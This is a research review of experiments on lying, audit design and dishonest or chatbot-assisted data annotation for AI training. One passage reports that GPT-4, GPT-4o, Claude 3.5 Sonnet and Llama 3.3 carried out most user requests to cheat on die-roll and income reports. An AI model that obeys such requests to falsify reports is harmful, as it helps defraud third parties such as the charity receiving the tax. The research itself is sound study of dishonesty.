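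Students who reported to a machine were much more likely to make suspicious claims than those who reported to a person. Chance alone would give 5.5% of people eight or more wins, but 20.9% of the students who reported to a machine claimed that many, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Claims of six or seven wins, which nobody would find odd, were about equally common in both groups. Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the difference, because the experimenters knew the students' names in every group and had told them that nobody would ask about the results. The more likely reason is that people care less about their image when no person receives the report.

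In a second experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, new students all reported a first round of tosses in the same way, then chose between a call and the form. About half chose each. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. The true link between dishonesty and choosing the form is probably stronger, because some students with many wins were merely lucky. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could concentrate audits on customers who avoid talking to a person.

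Other researchers have found less difference between audiences. Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people were about as honest by telephone as by computer. In *Man vs. Machine*, Biener and Waeber (2020) compared how honestly people reported a private random draw to a person and to a chatbot. People were most honest with a person who could show agency, meaning signs of an independent mind, and least honest with a chatbot that could not. But in the version published in 2024, people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with another person, which conflicts with the result in Zurich. The evidence that people lie more to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that they lie more on forms, which most annotators and users use to give feedback.

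### A machine that can catch a lie

The machines in these experiments only received reports. A machine that also checks them could discourage lying, particularly if people think it makes fewer mistakes than a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* tests this with 170 students in Paderborn. Each drew a card from an urn and reported its number, and one student per session won €15 times the number they had reported. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, so almost any higher report was a lie.

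Either the experimenter or a computer then decided whether to look at the winner's card. Both followed the same rules. The chance of a check rose with the number reported, and the chance of a penalty after a check rose with the size of the lie. For someone who had drawn a 2, each point of exaggeration added 10 percentage points to the overall chance of a penalty:

| Report after drawing a 2 | Chance of a penalty | Average prize |
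|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 0% | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €60 |

Reporting a 6 pays the most on average, but only slightly more than reporting a 5, so a cautious liar has reason to report a lower number. Some students learned these rules before they reported, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

| Auditor and rules | Students | Honest | Partial lie | Full lie |
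|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person, unknown rules | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, unknown rules | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students who knew the rules behaved similarly whether they faced the machine or the person, but nearly half of those who faced the machine without knowing the rules claimed a 6. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, but among liars who faced the machine, those who didn't know the rules told much bigger lies than those who did. The difference between machine and person under unknown rules is less certain, because it is based on 39 liars and is barely statistically significant.

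One possible reason is that people who can't calculate the risk of a penalty have no basis for choosing a moderate lie, so they either stay honest or claim the maximum. That alone doesn't explain why the machine had a larger effect than the person. The students thought human auditors were more likely to use discretion, and some may have expected a person to be more forgiving of a small lie. The result suggests that if a company screens annotators' work with software, keeping the rules secret may lead to fewer small distortions and more large ones.

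### Letting an AI system tell the lie

People can also have a machine make the report for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 Americans ten die rolls to report, each worth 1 to 6 cents. A computer displayed the rolls, so the researchers knew the truth. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three groups instructed a simple program to do it. A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and the results were very similar:

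| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly false or wholly false set of reports | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

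The way people delegated the task had a very large effect on honesty, even though the whole task was worth at most 60 cents. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people can get a false report without spelling it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit makes no false statement, whereas someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 has to describe the lie in full, which may be why most people in the rule-writing group stayed honest. Agne Kajackaite, one of the two economists behind the mind-game experiment, told Scientific American that she found this difference particularly interesting.

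The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted everyone who chose anything other than full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven (86%), which is about the share they found. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without clearly intending to cheat. The main results still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

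In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for an AI model. The writers described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the AI for more cheating than the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, although obeying would have earned them more.

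In a fourth study, participants declared income they had earned in a sorting task instead of reporting die rolls, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine intended to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and those who instructed a person intended to declare 85.0%. The AI models were again much more willing than people to carry out requests for full cheating, though they complied less than in the die-roll study. Explicit prohibitions at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance most. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about the people who gave the instructions are likely to stay relevant longer, and they apply to annotators who delegate their work to a chatbot. An annotator who asks for "quick ratings" can get careless ones without deciding to submit a false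 judgement.

### When a larger reward is likely to matter

Together, the experiments suggest that a larger reward increases lying mainly when nobody could prove the lie, or when people hold back because they worry about a victim and not about lying itself. When someone can see the lie, very high pay may make people more honest. In the ordinary die-roll task, where a lie is suspicious but hard to prove, the average effect of a larger reward is close to zero.

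A rater's preference between two answers is as private as a number in the mind game, so a single rating meets the first condition. But most raters gain almost nothing from a particular answer winning, and they leave a long record of other ratings. Evaluators are a more likely case, because an evaluator may deliver one verdict with a large contract at stake, and much of that verdict may be a matter of judgement that nobody can prove insincere. Checkable facts in the verdict, such as how often a system failed a test, are closer to the visible numbers in Rennes. A larger contract should therefore distort an evaluator's overall opinion more than the test results printed beside it, although participants in these experiments were not asked for opinions.

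## Who misreports, and whether laboratory honesty predicts conduct elsewhere

In every experiment described so far, some people lied while others facing the same choice told the truth. A company hiring people to rate AI answers would like to know in advance who will lie. It could look at traits such as age and gender, if these are related to honesty. It could also ask applicants to roll a die in private and report the result, if people who lie about dice tend to lie about other things too.

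### Four tasks and 44,050 choices

The broadest evidence on personal traits comes from *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), which combines 558 experiments (the abstract counts 565) covering 44,050 choices. People made their choices anonymously and for money, and nobody could punish a lie. The experiments used die rolls, coin tosses, sender-receiver games or the matrix task, in which participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, mark their own work and collect money for each grid they claim to have solved.

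| Task | Estimated share of people who lied | Amount of lying, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | 48% | 17% |
| Coin toss | 30% | 31% |

About as many people lied in the matrix task as in the die-roll task, but they told smaller lies. Anyone can roll a six, whereas in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant solved every grid, so a perfect score would look suspicious. People may therefore have told smaller lies to avoid looking dishonest. Some of the matrix "lies" may also have been miscounts.

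### Gender, age and field of study

In the experiments that recorded gender, 42% of men and 38% of women lied. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help anyone judge an individual. A person picked at random from a group with equal numbers of men and women would have a 40% chance of lying, and learning that the person is a man raises that only to 42%.

Age matters slightly more. The share of liars fell by 0.28 percentage points with each year of age, which gives about 47% at age 20 and 36% at 60. (The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, a summary of the same work, gives 35% for age 60.) At either age, a stranger is more likely to be honest than to lie. The experiments compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference may be between generations rather than an effect of ageing. The evidence about older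 people is also thinner, because half the participants were 24 or younger.

Gerlach and colleagues did not find that students of business or economics lie more than other students. They estimated that the share of liars was 4 percentage points higher among economics students, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points lower to 10 points higher.

In a separate meta-analysis, *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games*, Capraro (2018) combined 8,728 choices from 65 versions of the game and found that women were more honest overall. If half of men told the truth, his estimate implies that about 57% of women would.

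Men told more lies than women that helped themselves at the receiver's expense. They also told more altruistic white lies, which cost the liar money, and the gender gap was widest for these lies. Erat and Gneezy had found the opposite in their experiment. The results were inconclusive for lies that helped both sides.

If men lied more only because they were more selfish, they should have told fewer of the lies that cost them money. They did not, which suggests that women mind lying more. But the altruistic lies always raised the two players' total earnings, and earlier research had found men more generous than women when giving increases the total. Men may therefore have liked the outcome of these lies more, rather than minded lying less. Capraro's research group also ran 36 of the 65 versions, so they do not amount to 65 independent tests.

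### Experiments in which everybody lied

*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, criticised how Gerlach and colleagues estimated the share of liars in their meta-analysis. The meta-analysis includes several experiments in which 100% of people supposedly lied.

In one of these, 60 German students each tossed a coin four times in private and earned a euro for every tails they reported. The chance of getting no tails in four tosses is one in 16, so about four of 60 honest students would report none, but every student reported at least one. Gerlach and colleagues estimated honesty from the number of people who reported the worst outcome, much as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did with reported 6s, so they recorded that everybody had lied. But if 30 of the students were honest, the chance that all 30 got at least one tails would be (15/16)³⁰, or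 about 14%, so the result can't rule out that half the group told the truth.

Another "100%" came from an experiment in which people chose between rolling a die in front of the experimenter for a prize of €2 and rolling it in private for a prize of €1. Hardly anyone would choose the smaller prize without planning to cheat. Those who chose it did seem to cheat, but they were only 47% of the participants.

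In a reply printed with the post, Gerlach and colleagues accepted that they should have left this second experiment out and that they had miscoded two others. They also dropped experiments too small to give a reliable estimate. After these changes, the share of liars was 50% in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-toss tasks, almost the same as before.

The corrections do not address Joe and colleagues' deeper objection. The two tasks had different participants and prizes, so the averages can't show that coins make people more honest than dice. Of the 163 coin-toss results, 48 came from a single project that offered people in 16 countries a chocolate for reporting the winning side. Some participants may not have wanted it. If the project counted as one result instead of 48, the share of liars in coin-toss tasks would rise from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues agreed that only controlled experiments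 could explain the difference between the tasks.

The findings on gender and age, which Joe and colleagues did not examine, are more secure because they compare people within the same experiments, and a chocolate that tempts few people tempts few of either sex. The objection does apply to the finding on economics students, which compares one experiment with another.

Publication bias may also have skewed the averages. Gerlach and colleagues found signs in almost all their measures that researchers were more likely to publish some results than others.

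### Findings that did not hold up

Later evidence has undermined two of the best-known findings about honesty. One, from a 2012 paper, was that people were more truthful on a form if they signed it at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. The original researchers later repeated the work and found no such effect. In 2021 Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance company data on which the paper partly relied, and the journal retracted the paper.

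The other finding, reported by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in 2008, was that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on the matrix task. Many laboratories repeated the experiment together ten years later and found that this moral reminder did not reduce cheating.

The die-roll results don't depend on either claim. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used no signatures or reminders, and dozens of other teams have since found the same mixture of honesty, partial lies and full lies. The averages in the table above also exclude every experiment that reminded people of moral rules. The matrix task is more closely connected to the problems, since it comes from the same 2008 paper as the Ten Commandments result.

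### Are online workers less honest?

Many annotators find work through online platforms, so experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk resemble their situation more than experiments on students do. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that the share of liars was 11 percentage points higher among Mechanical Turk workers than among students. They suggest that many of these workers complete experiments every day and know that nobody can check a die roll, while a newcomer may not notice the opportunity to lie.

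That estimate compares workers with students in the same kind of setting. But Mechanical Turk workers always take part online, and people in online or telephone experiments tended to lie less than people in laboratories. Adding the two estimates for each task gives a fairer comparison with the usual student in a laboratory. The figures below are percentage points on the scale of the last column of the earlier table:

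| Task | Mechanical Turk workers compared with students | Online or telephone compared with laboratory | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | +26 | −11 | +15 |
| Coin toss | +21 | −24 | −3 |
| Die roll | +11 | −9 | +2 |

In the die-roll task, both estimates are so uncertain that each could easily be zero. There is no clear sign that online workers lie about dice more than laboratory students do. Judging by the sender-receiver games, online workers may deceive other people more readily, but these figures again compare different experiments.

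How a client pays its workers can also affect their honesty. Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos (2012), in *Cheating in the workplace*, gave people a task online and paid some of them partly through random bonuses. The bonuses made people cheat more and did not make them more productive.

### Fare-dodgers in Lyon

Traits reveal little, so a direct test of honesty might do better. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tried such a test on passengers in Lyon. Recruiters approached people without a monthly pass as they stepped off a tram or bus and invited them to a study in a nearby building. They asked the passengers to keep their used tickets, which the researchers would replace with new ones afterwards. Of the 244 who came, 102 could not show a valid ticket at the end.

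Each passenger rolled a die inside a sealed cup that only they could look into. Two sides of the die were blue and paid nothing, two were yellow and paid €3, and two were red and paid €5. Another 35 people had just paid a fine for fare-dodging at the office that collects them.

| Passengers | Reported €0 | Reported €3 | Reported €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid ticket (142) | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| No valid ticket (102) | 6% | 30% | 64% |
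| Had just paid a fine (35) | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Expected if all are honest | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Passengers without a ticket lied more than those with one. Dai and colleagues estimate that 18% of those without a ticket were fully honest about their die roll, compared with 40% of ticket holders. Those who had just paid a fine behaved like ticket holders. The fine may have reminded them of the rules, or people who turn up to pay a fine may be more honest than other fare-dodgers.

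The two groups clearly differ, but it is much harder to tell from one passenger's report whether that person had a ticket. The percentages mean that 65 people without a ticket and 65 people with one reported the top payment, so someone who reported it was as likely to have a ticket as not. Among the 114 passengers who reported less, 37 (32%) had no ticket. A company that screened applicants with this die roll and rejected everyone who claimed €5 would have turned away 65 of the 102 fare-dodgers and also 65 of the 142 people who had paid. Some of those 65 paying passengers would have rolled red and reported it honestly.

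Dai and colleagues also had the passengers play a game about an imaginary bus. For each of seven destinations, players chose whether to buy a ticket, knowing that there would be no inspectors. The researchers could see every choice. Thirty-three passengers had no valid ticket but said they never travelled without one. In the die-roll task, 64% of them claimed the top payment, the same share as among the passengers who had no ticket and admitted to dodging fares. In the bus game, they went without a ticket only 23% of the time, compared with 55% for those who admitted fare-dodging. People who hide their fare-dodging seem to lie when nobody can detect it and behave well when somebody can check, so a test that records their answers would miss them.

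### Overpaid students and disruptive pupils

Researchers can also test later conduct by overpaying participants. Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, had participants play the mind game, in which only the player knows the right answer. They paid the earnings by bank transfer, deliberately overpaid some people, and then emailed everyone the correct amount and asked whether the money had arrived. People who had claimed more in the game were less likely to report the overpayment. The correlation between cheating in the two settings was 0.31.

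If half of a group cheats in the laboratory and half of the same group keeps quiet about an overpayment, a correlation of 0.31 means that about two thirds of the laboratory cheats would keep quiet, compared with about one third of the others. As with the coin tosses in Zurich, luck probably makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they overpaid 93 students by €5. Of the 78 who kept the money, 65% had claimed the top payment in the die-roll task, compared with 40% of the 15 who returned it. The second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

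*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2015) reports an experiment with 162 pupils aged 12 to 20 at two Swiss schools. Each pupil tossed ten coins behind a screen and could keep those that landed on heads. The pupils took 63% of the coins, so they misreported roughly a quarter of their losing tosses. Their teachers, who did not see these results, rated how often each pupil disrupted class, failed to do homework and missed school.

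Pupils who took more coins behaved worse. A pupil who took all ten was expected to score 0.53 standard deviations higher on misbehaviour than one who took five, a moderate difference. But age, gender, school, test scores and family background together already accounted for 31.0% of the variation in misbehaviour, and adding the number of coins taken raised this only to 33.3%.

These studies suggest that people who lie for money in private also tend to break other rules, for example by missing homework or staying silent about an overpayment. Neither of these is a lie, and none of the studies tested whether such people also misstate their opinions.

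### When the link disappears

An experiment at the University of Essex ruled out lucky wins. The 249 participants had five seconds to pick a colour in their heads from a list of 60. They then saw three shorter lists and could claim up to £5 if their colour was on one of them. None of the colours on the shorter lists had been on the long one, so every claim was a lie. Few participants realised the lists didn't overlap, and 59% lied.

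A few days later, participants collected their earnings by writing on a form the amount the researchers owed them, which seemingly nobody could check. About 19% of those who left the form in a locker overstated the amount, as did about 5% of those who handed it to a researcher. People who had lied about the colours were no more likely to overstate their earnings than people who had told the truth. The correlation between lying about the colours and overstating earnings was 0.04 in the locker group and 0.08 in the other.

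The result from the 123 people in the locker group is hard to reconcile with a correlation as high as 0.31, but the true correlation could still be 0.2. So few people overstated their earnings that the experiment had little chance of detecting a link. A second task in the same experiment, a mind game with a die, did show a weak link to overstating in the locker group.

Claiming unearned money may also feel more like theft than giving a false answer about a colour does. Dai and colleagues mention a similar failure in a study of market sellers by List (2009). Cheating on agreements in a real market was correlated with cheating in an experiment that described a market, but hardly at all with cheating in an abstract one. The study had only 17 dishonest sellers. If its result is right, a test predicts conduct better when it resembles the situation of interest, and very few jobs involve anything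 like reporting a die roll.

### Predicting a person and predicting a group

A laboratory test can predict how many people will lie elsewhere without predicting which ones. If 30% of people lie in the laboratory and a different 30% lie at work, the test predicts the right total but does not show who will lie at work. A test can also identify the most dishonest people but overestimate the amount of lying, if the same people lie most in both settings but everyone lies less at work.

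The rate of lying in the laboratory is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. In Essex, 59% lied in the laboratory, and far fewer lied when they collected their money. Across the experiments Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, an estimated 49% of people lied in laboratories and 26% in field experiments. Some of that gap arises because researchers used different tasks in the two settings, but the field rate was still 15 percentage points lower after allowing for this and other differences. A developer who applied the laboratory rate to its raters would probably overestimate how much they lie.

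Comparisons between countries give mixed results. According to Gerlach and colleagues, Gächter and Schulz (2016) found that people in more corrupt countries reported higher die rolls, but the project that offered chocolates for coin tosses found no link between lying and corruption.

Experiments seem better at predicting how a change in conditions will alter behaviour. In a study that Dai and colleagues review, Armantier and Boly (2013) offered bribes to people grading exam papers, both in the laboratory and in a real grading job. Changes in conditions had similar effects in both settings, with higher wages, for example, making graders less likely to accept a bribe. The effect of a human audience also carried over. Students in Zurich lied less about coin tosses when they reported to a person, and people in Essex overstated their earnings less when they had to face a researcher. A company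 could use such results to choose between two ways of collecting ratings without knowing which of its raters are honest.

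## The view that paid annotators misreport mainly to save effort

A paid annotator who submits a rating claims that answer A is better than answer B and, usually without saying so, that they did the work themselves and carefully. On the view that annotators misreport mainly to save effort, the second claim is usually the false one. Annotators can earn the same money with less work by clicking at random or asking a chatbot.

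In the die-roll task, telling the truth takes no more effort than lying, because a person who has rolled a 2 already knows the answer. An annotator comparing two replies has to read and think about both before having a true answer to give. People's reluctance to misreport a die roll therefore doesn't show whether they would do that work.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) found that several contractors were fired from OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. These projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review others' work. An internal document forbids reviewers from using AI, including Grammarly and translation tools, or AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable.

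Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, AI-like punctuation such as too many dashes, and work submitted very quickly. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can hide them. Contractors also post doubtful examples in a chat channel and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, though people presumably post only the examples that look suspicious.

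Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

One dismissed contractor showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost", had felt no joy in the work and didn't feel they were contributing to society. Another person, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they had felt guilty at first but now chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst answer is sabotage, not just a way to save effort. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Under the theory of simple guilt, this belief would weaken guilt.

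These are a few anonymous accounts, so they can't show what share of contractors take shortcuts. One contractor told Cox that companies catch people "all the time", but in a group of thousands, the people caught could still be a small minority.

### Coin tosses that never happened

An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk separated skipping the work from lying for money. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, asked workers to toss a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported, on top of $1 for completing a survey. The researchers also recorded how long each worker spent on the page. When they had 28 students do the same task as fast as possible, with coins ready, the fastest took 27 seconds, so they assumed that anyone who answered in less than 30 seconds had not tossed a coin ten times.

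The table covers the 684 workers who had not sworn an oath beforehand:

| Time on the coin-toss page | Workers | Average heads reported | Reported ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 292 (43%) | 6.79 | 29.1% |
| 30 seconds or more | 392 (57%) | 5.98 | 9.4% |
| Expected if all are honest | | 5 | 0.1% |

At least 43% skipped the task, while only 18% of the whole group claimed ten heads. Some of those who took longer may have skipped it too.

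Of the workers who skipped the coin tosses and made up a number, 71% reported fewer than ten, the number that would have paid the most. Their two most common answers were five and ten. A worker who makes up a five earns no more than an honest worker can expect to earn, but saves a minute or so of tossing. An aversion to lying, or to looking like a liar, may have limited how much these workers claimed, but it did not get them to toss the coin.

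### How many crowd workers use chatbots

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used chatbots, and it depends on how hard the researchers looked. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. The survey didn't ask respondents to avoid AI, and nine of the 155 said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

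Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates of how many workers use chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a program to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero report what research participants on Prolific said about their own chatbot use.

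Other researchers have measured chatbot use directly. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the summarising task on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on three Prolific studies that recorded keystrokes to find answers that participants could not have typed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms and looked for people who repeatedly pasted text from elsewhere or said they had used AI.

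| Date | Workers | Task | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 44 on Mechanical Turk | Summarising an abstract | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | 168 on Prolific | Summarising an abstract | 33–35% |
| Reported in 2024 | About 800 on Prolific | Any written survey answers | 34% said they had done this |
| May–July 2025 | 928 on Prolific | Written answers in three studies | About 9%, including other outsourcing |
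| July–August 2025 | 50 on Prolific | Short survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 49 on Mechanical Turk | Short survey | 84% |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 don't prove that chatbot use fell, because the tasks differed. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, while giving a short opinion about drones is neither. The three keystroke studies also used deterrents. The 34% is the share of people who had ever used a chatbot for such answers, not the share who used one in a particular study.

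Pasting alone is a poor measure of AI use. Rilla and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of people in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text. Xu and Malkin's test is stricter, but no independent record confirms its results. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of their participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few groups working together may account for part of the 84%. The gap between platforms does fit workers' own reports. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, found that Mechanical Turk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on Prolific and a third platform, Clickworker.

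Fully automated answers seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

Some workers who use chatbots also lie about it. In a larger follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 people who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, based on signs such as text copied from its web page. When asked whether they had used it for the task, only 11 admitted it. The other 20 had no obvious payment to gain by denying it, but they may have feared losing their pay or looking like cheats.

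Requests and obstacles only partly deter workers from using chatbots. In the same follow-up, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people. They estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot, and 29% gave very poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking one shortcut seems to have led some workers to take another, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to avoid effort.

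People who use chatbots to answer surveys may not save time. Those whom Xu and Malkin suspected of doing so took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have been doing something else at the same time, or may have found pasting a chatbot's answers less tiring than thinking of their own.

### Writing text and choosing between answers

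Nearly all of these figures concern written text, but developers train reward models largely on choices between answers. A chatbot can save an annotator several minutes on a 100-word critique. It saves less time on a choice, because the annotator still has to give it the prompt and both answers. Clicking at random takes only a second. Annotators who want to save effort may therefore use chatbots for writing and click at random for choices.

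Xu and Malkin found some evidence for this view. Their survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people had a chatbot write their text and then clicked carelessly through the choices themselves. But the comparison is weak, because their published rates imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The gap may therefore reflect the platform rather than chatbot use.

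AI agents that operate a web browser can click as well as write, so annotators could outsource a choice as easily as a written answer. When Xu and Malkin tested agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. An agent might therefore expose an annotator who uses it, but companies that hire annotators can't rely on every agent to do so.

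In the training data, random clicks only shrink the lead of the answer that careful annotators prefer, but choices copied from a chatbot can reverse it. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, and a fifth of all annotators instead copy a chatbot that prefers B, A's share drops to 48% and B wins. The number of false labels it takes to mislead a reward model therefore depends partly on whether the errors favor the same answer. Copied choices are also harder to spot than copied text, because a click contains no odd wording or punctuation for a reviewer to notice.

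### When a shortcut is worth the risk

Suppose a shortcut saves an annotator effort worth $5 on a task. The company audits 5% of tasks, and getting caught costs the annotator $60 in lost work. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $60 = $3, so the shortcut is worth $2 on balance. An annotator who cares only about money and effort will take it. Others will do the work carefully only if falsely claiming to have done so would cost them more than $2 in discomfort. In general, an annotator is careful if

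lying cost > effort saved − (chance of getting caught × penalty).

The company could deter even an annotator with no lying cost by auditing more than one task in twelve (5/60, or about 8.3%). That assumes every audit reaches the right answer. Suppose instead that reviewers recognise 80% of the shortcuts they examine and wrongly accuse 10% of careful workers. The expected penalty is then $2.40 for a shortcut and 30 cents for careful work. The difference is only $2.10, so the lying cost would have to exceed $2.90 to deter a shortcut. False accusations are unfair to careful workers and also give them less reason to be careful.

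The result also depends on what people feel they are lying about. If each false rating feels like a separate lie, a lying cost of $3 is enough to keep the annotator in the first example careful. If they feel only that they are breaking a promise in their contract, the discomfort may come once while the gains keep adding up. An annotator with a one-off lying cost of $20 would not break the promise for a gain of $10 over five tasks, but would for $100 over fifty. None of the experiments on dice and coins tested this, although lying became more common over 20 rounds in the Rennes experiment with hidden numbers.

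### Hidden test questions

Companies can catch careless annotators by mixing ordinary tasks with golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract that pays annotators a base wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on the golden questions. They conclude that these questions should look like ordinary tasks and have answers that are as certain as possible.

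An example shows why certainty matters. Suppose the company hides ten golden questions among the tasks and pays the bonus to anyone who gets eight right. The table gives each annotator's chance of earning it:

| Annotator | Careful people agree with the company's answer 95% of the time | Careful people agree 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 99% | 17% |
| Careful on half the questions, random on the rest | 45% | 10% |
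| Always random | 5% | 5% |

The test separates careful annotators from those who answer at random very well when the answers are near-certain, but most careful annotators fail it when the answers are contested. Even with near-certain answers, someone who skips half the work has almost an even chance of getting the bonus.

Golden questions need to look ordinary because annotators who recognise them can answer those carefully and rush the rest. In a Prolific experiment, Liu and colleagues found that well-chosen golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option.

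Adding golden questions reduces the loss slowly because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so increasing n from 100 to 400 removes a little over half of it. In ordinary statistics, where annotators don't adjust to the test, the chance of mistaking a careless annotator for a careful one falls exponentially with n.

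A question with an obvious answer can catch random clicking, but a chatbot will probably get it right, as all three chatbots did on Xu and Malkin's reading question. An annotator could therefore pass every golden question by copying a chatbot, and still submit the chatbot's answers instead of their own on the contested questions, which are the reason for asking people.

### Paying for agreement that a chatbot can't explain

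Peer prediction needs no known answers. It scores annotators by comparing their answers with those of other people who did the same tasks. Simply paying them to agree would reward everyone for using the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt the method to deal with this. It works as follows for a choice between A and B:

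1. The company has a chatbot answer the questions and groups together those to which it gave the same answer.
2. Within a group, it checks how often an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same question.
3. It then checks how often the annotator's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group.
4. The annotator's score is the first rate minus the second.

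Suppose the chatbot chose A on every question in a group. People in general prefer A on 70% of these questions and B on the other 30%, and a careful annotator reports the general preference nine times out of ten. Here is how three annotators would score against a careful colleague:

| Annotator | Agrees on the same question | Agrees on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |
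| Copies the chatbot | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The annotator who copies the chatbot says A every time, so they agree with the colleague just as often whether or not the two are answering the same question. Two annotators who both copied the chatbot would always agree but still score 0. An annotator can earn a positive score only by noticing something that the chatbot missed and that other people also notice.

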